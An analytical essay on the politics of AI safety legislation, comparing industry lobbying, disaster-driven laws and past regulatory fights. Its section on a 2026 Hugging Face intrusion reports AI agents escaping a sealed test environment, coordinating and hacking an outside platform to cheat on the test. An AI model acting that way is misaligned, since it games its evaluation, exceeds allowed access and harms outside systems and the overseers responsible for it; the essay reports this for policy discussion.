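Leading the Future wanted to defeat Bores partly as a warning to others. It was following the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024 and helped produce a Congress friendlier to crypto. Legislators who heed such a warning decide not to introduce a bill, so its effect leaves almost no record. Unspent money can also deter them. Kalla and Broockman compare studying only the money that donors spend to studying guns only in robberies where someone fires a shot. By that logic, the $34 million that Leading the Future's network still held in late October may have influenced members who never saw one of its advertisements.

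The warning also harmed the people who issued it. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees protested and Brockman dropped a second planned donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would give no more. A state legislator could reasonably conclude from the race that a safety bill brings $8 million of attacks, or that it brings $19 million of support. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, thought that members would fear angry voters more than the industry's money, and exit polls showing hostility to AI and data centres give them some reason to.

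Money probably affects a bill most dependably by delaying it. A company that wants no new law can succeed by helping one committee chair or 41 senators hold out, then doing so again the next year. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, noted that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Delay matters more in AI than in most industries because developers may release several generations of models while a bill waits.

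Donors can also weaken support for a bill without changing anyone's vote. One lobbyist told Baumgartner and colleagues about an ally who voted the way the lobbyist wanted but "did not twist arms" because he hoped to raise money from the high-tech industry. Roll-call records would still list him as a supporter. A frontier AI bill that needs a few more senators could fail because its sponsor votes yes but doesn't press colleagues for their votes.

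When a bill looks likely to pass, companies can try to change its wording. Anthropic won amendments to SB 1047 and later to the audit law in Illinois, and in autumn 2026 it circulated a complete federal draft. This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory well, since sponsors who already wanted a law accepted expert help in writing it. Such help can make a law easier to carry out, as the Illinois amendments did by specifying who could be an auditor. It can also serve the company, as with the clause in Anthropic's federal draft that would stop every agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model. A busy legislator may find it hard to tell the two kinds of help apart, particularly if only the lobbyist has seen a frontier model tested.

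## Do disasters get safety laws passed?

A disaster can get a safety bill passed within months, even if industry has delayed it for years. Two of the main US drug laws passed this way, in 1938 and 1962. But many disasters lead to no law, and by 4 December 2026 Congress had not passed one in response to that summer's AI incidents.

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for a crisis, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience. The political scientist Thomas Birkland gave it a stricter meaning in *After Disaster* (1997), which compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His definition, as DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) quote it in *During Disaster*, has four parts:

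- The event is sudden and relatively rare.
- It does harm or reveals that harm could follow.
- The harm is or could be concentrated on a particular place or community.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events, because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get. The fourth part matters because an industry usually knows about its own problems first and can prepare an answer. When everyone finds out on the same day, critics have a better chance of explaining the event to the public before the industry does.

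*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of the disasters it studied changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups often mobilised afterwards, some to widen the issue and others to contain it, so the result depends partly on which groups have already organised. Earthquakes tended to prompt more policy activity than hurricanes because seismologists and engineers had long pressed for safer buildings, while hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates.

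Public attention fades before most bills can pass. In 1972 Anthony Downs described a cycle in which public alarm declines once people see what a solution would cost. DeLeo and colleagues say the window for new policy lasts roughly as long as the press and public follow the disaster and the recovery. Opponents can use that time to promote a different account of what went wrong, which is one reason school shootings rarely change the law despite getting so much attention. A single accident also tends not to be enough to open that window. DeLeo and colleagues cite research by O'Donovan in which windows opened only after people had experienced the same problem repeatedly.

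A policy monopoly may also keep an accident from changing policy. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones used the term for stable arrangements that control both how people define an issue and who can reach the institutions that decide it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) uses the concept to explain why policy on issues that reach the agenda so often stays unchanged. Under a policy monopoly, an accident changes policy only if it helps outsiders break that control.

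### Four disasters and their laws

In autumn 1937, a Tennessee drug company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new antibacterial drug, without testing it for toxicity. The solvent was a poison related to antifreeze. Seventy-one adults and 34 children died, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The drug law of 1906 banned false claims but did not require companies to get approval for new medicines. Officials could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

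Congress had been considering a replacement for the 1906 law since 1933. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, reports that legislators had settled most of their disagreements by 1937 but the bill had stalled. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. The deaths also led Congress to add a requirement, absent from earlier drafts, that companies give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

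The 1962 amendments began as a campaign about drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959, and his 1961 bill would have limited drug patents and required proof that new drugs worked. In June 1962, other senators and Kennedy administration officials agreed on a much weaker version. Then, on 15 July, *The Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Congress restored the requirement to prove effectiveness, though not Kefauver's patent limits. It also added stronger requirements, including explicit FDA approval for each new drug, which could previously be sold if the FDA let a deadline pass. President Kennedy signed the law on 10 October, less than three months after the newspaper story.

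On the night of 2 December 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. It killed more than 2,000 people by the first official count and many thousands by later estimates. In August 1985, a leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital, which made it hard to treat Bhopal as a foreign problem. Several states already had laws giving the public a right to know about chemicals. Congress also had to renew Superfund, the programme for cleaning up toxic waste, and attached federal disclosure rules to the renewal bill, which President Reagan signed on 17 October 1986. The law required companies to tell local emergency planners which hazardous chemicals they held, and many manufacturers had to report each year how much they released.

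On 14 December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, proposed an amendment to require background checks for sales at gun shows and online. Around 90 per cent of Americans told pollsters they wanted checks on all buyers. The National Rifle Association opposed the amendment and argued for armed guards in schools. On 17 April 2013, the Senate voted 54 to 46 in favour, but the amendment needed 60 votes and failed.

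| Disaster | Proposal that already existed | Organised opposition | Who got the blame | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide, 1937 | A bill in Congress since 1933 | Drug makers, largely satisfied by 1937 | One manufacturer | Law after about eight months |
| Thalidomide, 1962 | A bill that senators had just weakened | Drug companies, strong until July | Drug companies | Law within three months of the US news |
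| Bhopal, 1984 | State laws, and a Superfund bill due for renewal | Chemical companies, mainly against reporting emissions | Union Carbide | Law after 22 months |
| Sandy Hook, 2012 | Older proposals, one of which the Senate had passed in 1999 | Gun-rights groups, strong throughout | The gunman, gun laws, mental-health care or school security, depending on the speaker | Amendment failed after four months |

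All four disasters had a proposal ready in some form, so that can't explain why only three led to laws. Strong opposition alone doesn't explain it either, because the drug companies had just beaten Kefauver when thalidomide became front-page news, and the drug law still passed. A better explanation is whether the proposal regulated those blamed for the disaster. The first three laws regulated the kind of company that had caused the harm. The background-check amendment would have regulated gun sales, but the Sandy Hook gunman had used guns that his mother bought legally, so opponents could say that the checks would not have stopped him.

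The voting rule also mattered. The Senate majority for background checks would have been enough in a chamber without a 60-vote threshold, and New York and Connecticut tightened their own gun laws within four months of the shooting. Congress passed a modest gun law in June 2022, after further mass shootings in Buffalo and in Uvalde, Texas. That fits O'Donovan's finding about repeated experience, though Congress took nearly ten years to act.

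Because these four cases are famous, they can't show how often disasters lead to laws. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls it a commonplace among scholars that new regulation follows a crisis, tragedy or scandal. But anyone who starts with a law and looks back for a tragedy will usually find one. A fair test would start with accidents and count the laws that followed, and it would include many accidents that led to no law.

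### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. The agent did this to cheat on the test, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the exercise. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that about 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the intrusion. At the end of July, Anthropic reported that its own models had gained access to outside systems three times.

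The intrusion meets Birkland's definition in most respects. It was sudden and unusual, and it revealed a danger that people outside the field had mostly treated as hypothetical. But nobody died, and the known damage was limited to a few technology companies. The public learned the details over more than two months, largely from the company responsible. Senator Andy Kim worried at the hearing that many similar incidents might never become public. Families and doctors could see in 1937 that the drug was killing people, but an AI incident inside a company's test may become a focusing event only if the company discloses it. This gives advocates another reason to want mandatory incident reports.

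The list below covers the main official responses. Besides FedScoop and Liu, it draws on Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026), Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

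| Date in 2026 | Response | What it led to by early December |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act | Still in committee |
| 23 July | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act | Trahan was rewriting it |
| 4 August | The White House met AI companies about rules for frontier models | Testing remained voluntary |
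| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and sent OpenAI 16 questions | A hearing three weeks later |
| 10 September | Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to share information with federal cybersecurity agencies | No new legal duty |
| Same week | Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development | No vote |
| 29 September | President Trump and six companies signed an accord | Voluntary deadlines, set on 3 December |
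| 30 September | Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to testify |
| 4 October | Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials | Report due around 1 February 2027 |

None of these responses put a new legal duty on developers, and the incident cannot have caused all of them. In June, before the intrusion, Obernolte and Trahan had published the draft that became the FRONTIER Act. They introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but Obernolte told the Los Angeles Times it had been "a long time in the making". The Kill Switch Act appeared on the day the FRONTIER Act was introduced, and Lieu's press release also cited the administration's use of export controls against Anthropic's models. The August meeting followed from an executive order Trump signed in June.

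It is also doubtful that the summer's breaches prompted the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of several AI companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the investigation as part of the enforcement pressure that followed the breaches, but Axios reported in September that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion.

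The incident more clearly caused Hawley's inquiry and the September hearing. The incident also gave legislators a new argument for measures they already wanted, as Kingdon's theory would predict. Obernolte cited it when he asked for more resources for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Trahan used it and Anthropic's disclosure to call for hearings on her bill.

It was less obvious how to respond to the intrusion. Hawley told the September hearing that a company should pay for damage its system causes. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, recommended independent evaluations throughout development, while an executive from a cybersecurity firm wanted better sharing of information about attacks. Senator Joni Ernst warned that China would not pause if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which heavily restricts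 the internet, would let AI agents operate without controls. The speakers agreed that the intrusion was serious, but their proposals would have required several laws from different committees.

Some of them also thought that existing law might cover the intrusion. On 29 September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit meritless. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that criminal statutes usually require proof of human intent, which is hard to apply to an autonomous agent, and suggested strict liability for serious harm. Opponents of new legislation can argue that existing law is enough if the lawsuit succeeds, and supporters can point to a specific gap if it fails.

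On the three points in the table of disasters, the intrusion looked fairly promising for a safety law. Proposals existed, though no committee had approved them. Critics could blame a specific company, OpenAI. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, called the intrusion a foreseeable failure and noted that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off during the test. Industry opposition was divided, and in September OpenAI itself asked for mandatory national rules. But the intrusion did not have a large number of victims, and the president did not want a law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus in mid-September to Trump's opposition. A day later, only eight weeks after the disclosure, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the window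 to act before the midterms "essentially shut".

The election may have reopened the window. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP in December that she was more hopeful about federal rules than a year earlier. She credited public engagement and state laws. Her explanation is reasonable, because the summer's incidents, the states' new laws and the change of majority all happened within five months, and no one can measure their effects separately.

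### The White House accord

The administration's main answer to the summer's alarm was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump signed on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promised four layers of control:

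- internal controls during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats
- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest

The first layer includes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which presumably reflects the summer's incidents. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies how to test a model. Trump called it "morally binding", but no agency enforces it. Each company can therefore choose a lenient auditor, or stop complying, without breaking a law.

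At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors and set up their internal teams by 31 December. They promised to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and said they would aim to hold their board committees' first compliance reviews by then, according to CNA. These are the first commitments in the accord that an outsider can easily check.

A voluntary accord can weaken the case for a law, since legislators who would rather not vote can say that the companies are already dealing with the problem. The chemical industry tried something similar in 1985, when its trade association started a programme of community awareness and emergency planning after Bhopal, but Congress still passed its disclosure law the following year. The accord might even help a future bill, because a company that already pays an auditor has less to lose from an audit requirement.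 The accord also includes the concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reports, and a bill's sponsor could quote that to all six companies.

### Should advocates wait for a disaster?

The strongest reason for campaigners to spend money before an accident, even if laws follow accidents, is that the harm may be irreversible. After the sulfanilamide deaths, Congress could still protect future patients. It might not get that chance after a model escaped human control or helped someone release an engineered disease. Hobbhahn told the senators that the summer's incidents were "our warning shots" and that the next might end worse. AI accidents may grow gradually, with each one giving legislators time to respond. The events of 2026 are consistent with that, but they are also consistent with good luck,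 and campaigners would need to know which explanation is right to justify waiting.

A law passed after a disaster may also address the wrong problem. The best-known requirement of the 1962 law was proof that drugs work, but thalidomide did work as a sedative, and the 1938 safety rule had already allowed Kelsey to keep it off the American market. The 1986 law required reports on routine chemical releases, but Congress did not order federal rules to prevent accidents like Bhopal's until 1990. Both laws may have been good, but they were imperfect responses to the disasters that got them passed.

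The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. It would require large developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Defying an emergency order would cost a company up to $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face intrusion began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have applied to it, even though Lieu and Moran cited the intrusion when they introduced the bill.

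Haste can also produce rules that don't work. On 15 January 2013, a month after the Sandy Hook shooting, New York passed a gun law that limited magazines to seven rounds. Hardly anyone made magazines of that size, so legislators had to change the rule within months, and a federal judge struck down what remained of the seven-round limit at the end of the year. A rushed AI law could contain a similar mistake, such as requiring a test that no laboratory can perform. Legislators can also pass a law quickly without learning much from the accident. DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after disasters just send more money to existing programmes.

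Drafting in advance reduces the last two risks. Sponsors have time to consult engineers and the agencies that would enforce the law, and to check that its definitions cover what they intend. By 1937 legislators had argued about the drug bill for four years, so they could concentrate on the new question of safety before sale. But a bill written early reflects what worried its sponsors at the time. Kefauver had been worried about overpriced and useless drugs, which is largely why Congress answered thalidomide with a law about effectiveness. An AI bill's sponsors could guard against this by testing their draft on several imagined incidents, including theft of a model, misuse by a customer and an escape during internal testing. Lieu and Moran now have a real case to test theirs on, and could correct the wording if they have to reintroduce the bill in January.

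## Which earlier regulatory bills survived, and on what terms?

Most regulatory bills are not prompted by a single disaster, so their sponsors have to bargain for support. Two of five such efforts in the United States produced binding law, one limiting ozone-depleting chemicals and the other reforming chemicals regulation in 2016. The recombinant DNA bills of the 1970s, the 2009 climate bill and the privacy bills of 2022 and 2024 all failed. In every case, some of the companies or institutions facing regulation wanted a single national or international rule, so their support alone was not enough to produce binding law.

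### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some feared that altered bacteria might spread disease and called for a pause on certain experiments. In February 1975, more than 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, issued detailed guidelines. Scientists who broke them could lose their grants, but the guidelines did not bind companies that funded their own research.

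Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA research between 1976 and 1979, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill was among the strictest. It would have created a federal commission to license laboratories, with inspectors and fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. A milder House bill would have applied NIH's safety standards to every laboratory for two years, with a $5,000 civil penalty, while a commission studied what to do next.

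Burke Zimmerman, a congressional aide who worked on the House bill, wrote in a memo, *The Recombinant DNA Act* (1978), that the White House, NIH, the relevant subcommittees and most scientists agreed that the safety guidelines were sound and should cover everyone. The earlier bills had still stalled, partly because members kept proposing amendments on minor procedural points.

The main dispute was over whether federal law should override local rules. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a moratorium on recombinant DNA research that lasted seven months, and Harvard then lobbied for a federal law that would override local ones. Chira reports in *Red Tape and DNA* that Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. Environmental groups and Kennedy defended local powers.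 The House sponsors offered a compromise under which a city could keep a stricter rule only if it was necessary to protect health or the environment. Harvard had withdrawn its support from an earlier version when an amendment weakened the override, while Kennedy would not accept a strong override. The House bill was out of committee by June 1978, but Congress never enacted it.

The case for a law was getting weaker. According to Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories*, some scientists who had first raised the alarm became convinced that the work was safe and lobbied against Kennedy's bill. NIH relaxed its guidelines in January 1979, after experiments with the bacterium *E. coli* had done no harm. The Congressional Research Service (1982) found that most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

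The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH committee overseeing the research, thought the arrangement worked partly because the federal government funded most of it. In his foreword to NIH director Fredrickson's memoir, Walters estimated that the caution had delayed research by two or three years at most. The guidelines were also easier to revise than a statute, which was one reason Fredrickson preferred them.

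### Toxic chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ban a chemical that posed an unreasonable risk, but required it to use the "least burdensome" measure that gave enough protection. In 1989 the EPA banned most products containing asbestos, which causes cancer. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban. The court found that the EPA had not properly considered milder measures such as labelling or partial bans, according to the American Bar Association's *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* (2026). After the ruling, the EPA never again tried to use the original law to ban a chemical already on the market (Rothschild, 2024).

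The federal law was too weak to threaten the industry much, but states began restricting chemicals themselves, and the European Union adopted much stricter rules in 2006. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, came to support a stronger federal law that would limit what states could do. In 2013 Senators Frank Lautenberg, a Democrat, and David Vitter, a Republican, introduced a joint bill, and Congress negotiated over it for three years.

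Under the law that resulted, the EPA no longer has to choose the least burdensome measure, and it judges whether a chemical is dangerous without considering costs. It can also charge companies fees to help pay for the work. In return, a federal decision on a chemical usually prevents states from regulating the same risk, and states generally cannot add restrictions while the EPA is studying a high-priority chemical. But states kept restrictions imposed before 22 April 2016, and they can apply for waivers. The House passed the bill by 403 to 12 and the Senate by voice vote, and President Obama signed it on 22 June 2016, according to McLean (2019), in *Three Years After*.

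The bargain addressed each side's main complaint. Companies got relief from future state laws, but only on chemicals that the EPA had dealt with. California and other active states kept their existing laws. The moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 offered no such trade.

The EPA has been slow to use its new powers. According to Chai and Mui, its first proposal on asbestos would only have required companies to give 90 days' notice before starting any of 14 listed uses. In 2024, 35 years after its first asbestos ban, the agency banned chrysotile, the only type still imported. Industry challenged the rule, and Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* reported in early 2026 that the case was before the same appeals court that had struck down the first ban. The Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization's *Ten Years After TSCA Reform* (2026) concludes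 "yes and not yet" on whether the 2016 law has delivered on its promise.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 scientists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The United States ended their use in most sprays in 1978, but world production was rising again by the early 1980s.

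DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, led industry opposition to further limits on CFCs until about 1985. In a 1986 position statement, it said it had expected any damage to be gradual, leaving time to study the science before regulating. From 1986 to 1988 it lobbied for a binding treaty and then for stricter limits, according to Smith (1998). Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It froze CFC production at 1986 levels from 1990 and aimed to halve CFC use by the end of the century. The US Senate approved it by 83 to 0 in March 1988. Ten days later, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs, citing new findings from a panel assembled by NASA. It gave no timetable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to phase CFCs out by 2000.

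Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's money in the air* that DuPont was following its economic interests. CFCs were becoming less profitable, the company had promising alternatives, and a treaty would create a market for them. The discovery of a hole in the ozone layer and the threat of domestic regulation added to the pressure. Falkner (2005) argues in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that companies' choices of technology also shaped the regulation, though scholars usually credit regulation with forcing companies to innovate.

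Substitutes for CFCs were not ready when governments signed the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reports that in March 1988, company officials thought replacements for the main uses, chiefly refrigeration, were at least five years away. But DuPont could see a realistic way to stay in a market worth $2.7 billion a year. Manufacturers that used CFCs had a harder time because they had to redesign their products while also meeting new efficiency rules for appliances.

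A critical case study by Greenpeace, *Du Pont*, disputes that the company led the way. It says DuPont suspended its research on alternatives once President Reagan took office, because it no longer expected political pressure. In 1987, DuPont told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". DuPont could have opposed unilateral regulation and still supported a treaty, since a national limit would have bound it but not its foreign competitors. If Greenpeace is right about the research, the substitutes also depended partly on politics, because DuPont worked on them only when it expected regulation.

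### The 2009 climate bill

The American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called Waxman–Markey after its sponsors, would have set a national cap on greenhouse gas emissions and tightened it over time. Companies would have needed allowances to emit and could have traded them.

The bill grew out of the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), in which more than two dozen chief executives and the leaders of several large environmental groups had negotiated a blueprint. Over the course of the campaign, the environmental groups conceded many free allowances to polluters, along with offsets, which let a company pay for reductions elsewhere instead of cutting its own emissions. The bill also barred states from running their own emissions caps from 2012 to 2017. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in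 Firm Value* (2019). (This EPIC is an energy institute at the University of Chicago, not the privacy group.)

The House passed the bill by 219 to 212 in June 2009, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. If those eight had voted no, it would have failed by 211 to 220. It needed 60 votes in the Senate. A similar bill had won 48 votes there in 2008, and its sponsors claimed the support of six more senators who were absent. In July 2010, the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up without holding a vote.

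In the best-known explanation, *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) argues that the campaign relied on a bargain among insiders just as the Republican Party was moving sharply to the right. The bargain was also uneven, because companies in USCAP could negotiate favourable terms while belonging to trade associations that opposed the bill. The environmental groups could not demand tougher terms without losing their partners, so they kept conceding.

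Skocpol compares the climate campaign with the one for health-care reform, which Congress passed in March 2010. The coalition Health Care for America Now spent $47 million over two years, much of it on organising unions and community groups in dozens of states, which kept pressing House Democrats when the bill was in danger. Climate campaigners spent more, but mostly on expertise, negotiations and advertising. In May 2009 only 24 per cent of Americans told a pollster that they understood what "cap and trade" meant, while opponents were telling families that the policy would cost them up to $3,100 a year.

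Eric Pooley wrote a book on the campaign and later joined the Environmental Defense Fund, a leading member of USCAP. He replied in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* that the business partnership was the most effective part of the campaign and the main reason the House passed the bill. He thought the campaigners had always planned to build outside pressure too but did it badly, and that President Obama put health care first.

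Joe Romm, a climate writer, argued in Grist that the worst mistake was failing to use budget reconciliation, which needs only 51 votes. He cites Pooley's book, which reports that Reid was considering reconciliation until two leaders of USCAP talked him out of it. One of them, the head of Duke Energy, saw the 60-vote threshold as insurance that the bill would meet his specifications. In *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate*, Skocpol replied that more than two dozen Democratic senators had voted in April 2009 to rule out reconciliation for climate legislation.

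That answer seriously weakens Romm's argument, because Democrats who wanted the bill to pass would not have voted in such numbers against an easier route. It also weakens Pooley's complaint about Obama, who would have had to persuade many senators from coal-dependent states. But it doesn't prove that a larger grassroots campaign would have succeeded. Unlike health reform, the climate bill needed Republican votes, so its campaign faced a different task.

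The bill's costs may explain its failure better than the campaign's tactics do. In Legal Planet's *Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy Design* (2013), an economist cites his own finding that conservative representatives from poor, high-carbon districts did not vote for carbon regulation. Online searches for "global warming" also fell in states where unemployment rose. Free allowances could compensate a power company, but they did not reassure voters who expected higher energy bills. The Daily Beast's *Why Did Cap and Trade Fail* adds that voters had reason to object to paying for cuts that would not affect emissions in China or India.

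In Grist's *Beyond baby steps*, the climate activist Bill McKibben objected instead that a bill weak enough to pass might do too little to limit warming, however well its supporters campaigned.

### Federal privacy law

In July 2022, a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 to 2. The bill would have given Americans national rights over their personal data and replaced most state privacy laws. Both parties had helped write it, but they disagreed mainly about state law and whether people could sue companies directly. To win over critics, the sponsors let people sue after two years instead of four and let California's privacy agency enforce the federal law, according to WilmerHale's *Federal Privacy Proposal Advances Through House Committee* (2022). They also exempted some smaller businesses from these lawsuits.

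These concessions did not satisfy the people who could stop the bill. IAPP's *New draft bipartisan US federal privacy bill unveiled* reports that California's representatives did not want Congress to replace their state's stronger law, and that Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, kept the bill from a floor vote. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rejected it because she wanted a stronger right to sue.

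In April 2024, Cantwell and the Republican chair of the House committee, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, released a new bill, the American Privacy Rights Act. It would have let people sue as soon as the law took effect. Cantwell was now a sponsor, but House Republicans objected to letting people sue. A subcommittee approved a draft in May. In June the sponsors removed provisions on civil rights and algorithmic decisions, but that did not win over enough Republicans. On 27 June, the committee cancelled its scheduled vote, according to Hunton's *House Committee Postpones Markup Amid New Privacy Bill Updates* (2024). Neither bill got a vote in the full House or the Senate.

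In April 2026, House Republicans tried again, without Democrats, to pass a national privacy law. *One Nation, One Privacy Law* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains that their SECURE Data Act would displace any state law that "relates to" its provisions and would not let individuals sue. Null (2026) complains in *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises* that the sponsors copied business-friendly laws in states such as Kentucky and Virginia. While Congress argued, the number of states with general privacy laws rose from five in mid-2022 to more than 20, and many of the newer laws were mild. The delay therefore enlarged the patchwork of state laws and gave Congress a weaker model for a national one.

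Narrower legislation has made more progress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (June 2026) reported that House members from both parties had agreed to add privacy and data-broker provisions to a children's online safety bill.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The table compares the five fights.

| Fight | Strictness | Who would bear the costs | Substitutes | Split among those regulated | Treatment of state or local law | Outcome |
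|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1977–78 | From temporary safety rules to licensing | Universities and a few companies | None, but safer methods existed | Harvard wanted a national law; some scientists resisted | Never settled | No law; guidelines stayed |
| Chemicals, 2016 | Bans possible after a long review | Chemical companies | Varied by chemical | Main trade association in favour | Partial override | Law passed |
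| Ozone, 1987–90 | Freeze, then phase-out | A few producers and many manufacturers | In development | DuPont changed sides | Not a main dispute | Treaty, then tighter limits |
| Climate, 2009–10 | National cap on emissions | Energy users, especially in coal states | Partial and often costly | Deep | State caps suspended for six years | Passed the House only |
| Privacy, 2022–24 | Broad data rights and private lawsuits | Companies in most industries | Less use of personal data | Mainly over details | Broad override | Stopped before a House vote |

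None of the factors in the table explains the outcomes by itself. The DNA bills would have imposed costs on a small group, and major companies supported the climate bill, but all of these bills failed.

A combination of two conditions fits the cases better. Both successful measures offered the leading companies a benefit, with chemical companies getting relief from new state laws and DuPont getting a new market. Neither measure badly hurt any other group that could block it. The climate bill could compensate companies but not reassure the coal states, and the privacy bills gave companies relief from state laws largely at California's expense. But with only five cases and so many differences among them, other combinations would fit too.

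The table also leaves out how the evidence of danger changed. Fears about recombinant DNA faded while Congress was debating, but the evidence of ozone loss grew stronger. DuPont cited that evidence when it changed its position.

### How well the pattern fits AI

As in the ozone case, a few large companies would bear most of the direct cost of regulating frontier AI, and sponsors can negotiate with nearly all of them. The climate bill might have raised energy costs in particular states, but a rule on safety plans or audits would not. No group of legislators therefore has the same local reason to vote no as the 44 House Democrats who opposed the climate bill in 2009.

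AI companies also want one national rule, as Harvard and the chemical companies did. The chemicals law suggests a compromise between broadly overriding state laws and setting a federal minimum that states can freely exceed. Congress could leave the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois in place and block new state rules only on risks that a federal agency had already addressed. Companies would then have a reason to want the agency to act. Safety advocates would have to trust the agency not to issue a weak rule just to keep the states out.

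Disputes over private lawsuits have so far been less of an obstacle for frontier AI bills than for privacy bills, but they could easily return because OpenAI and Senator Hawley want opposite rules on liability.

The most important difference from ozone regulation is that AI developers have no substitute ready. DuPont could give up one refrigerant and sell another, but a developer barred from releasing a model has no equally capable replacement that everyone accepts as safe. This matters a lot for licensing or a pause, but much less for disclosure and audits, which let companies keep selling the same product.

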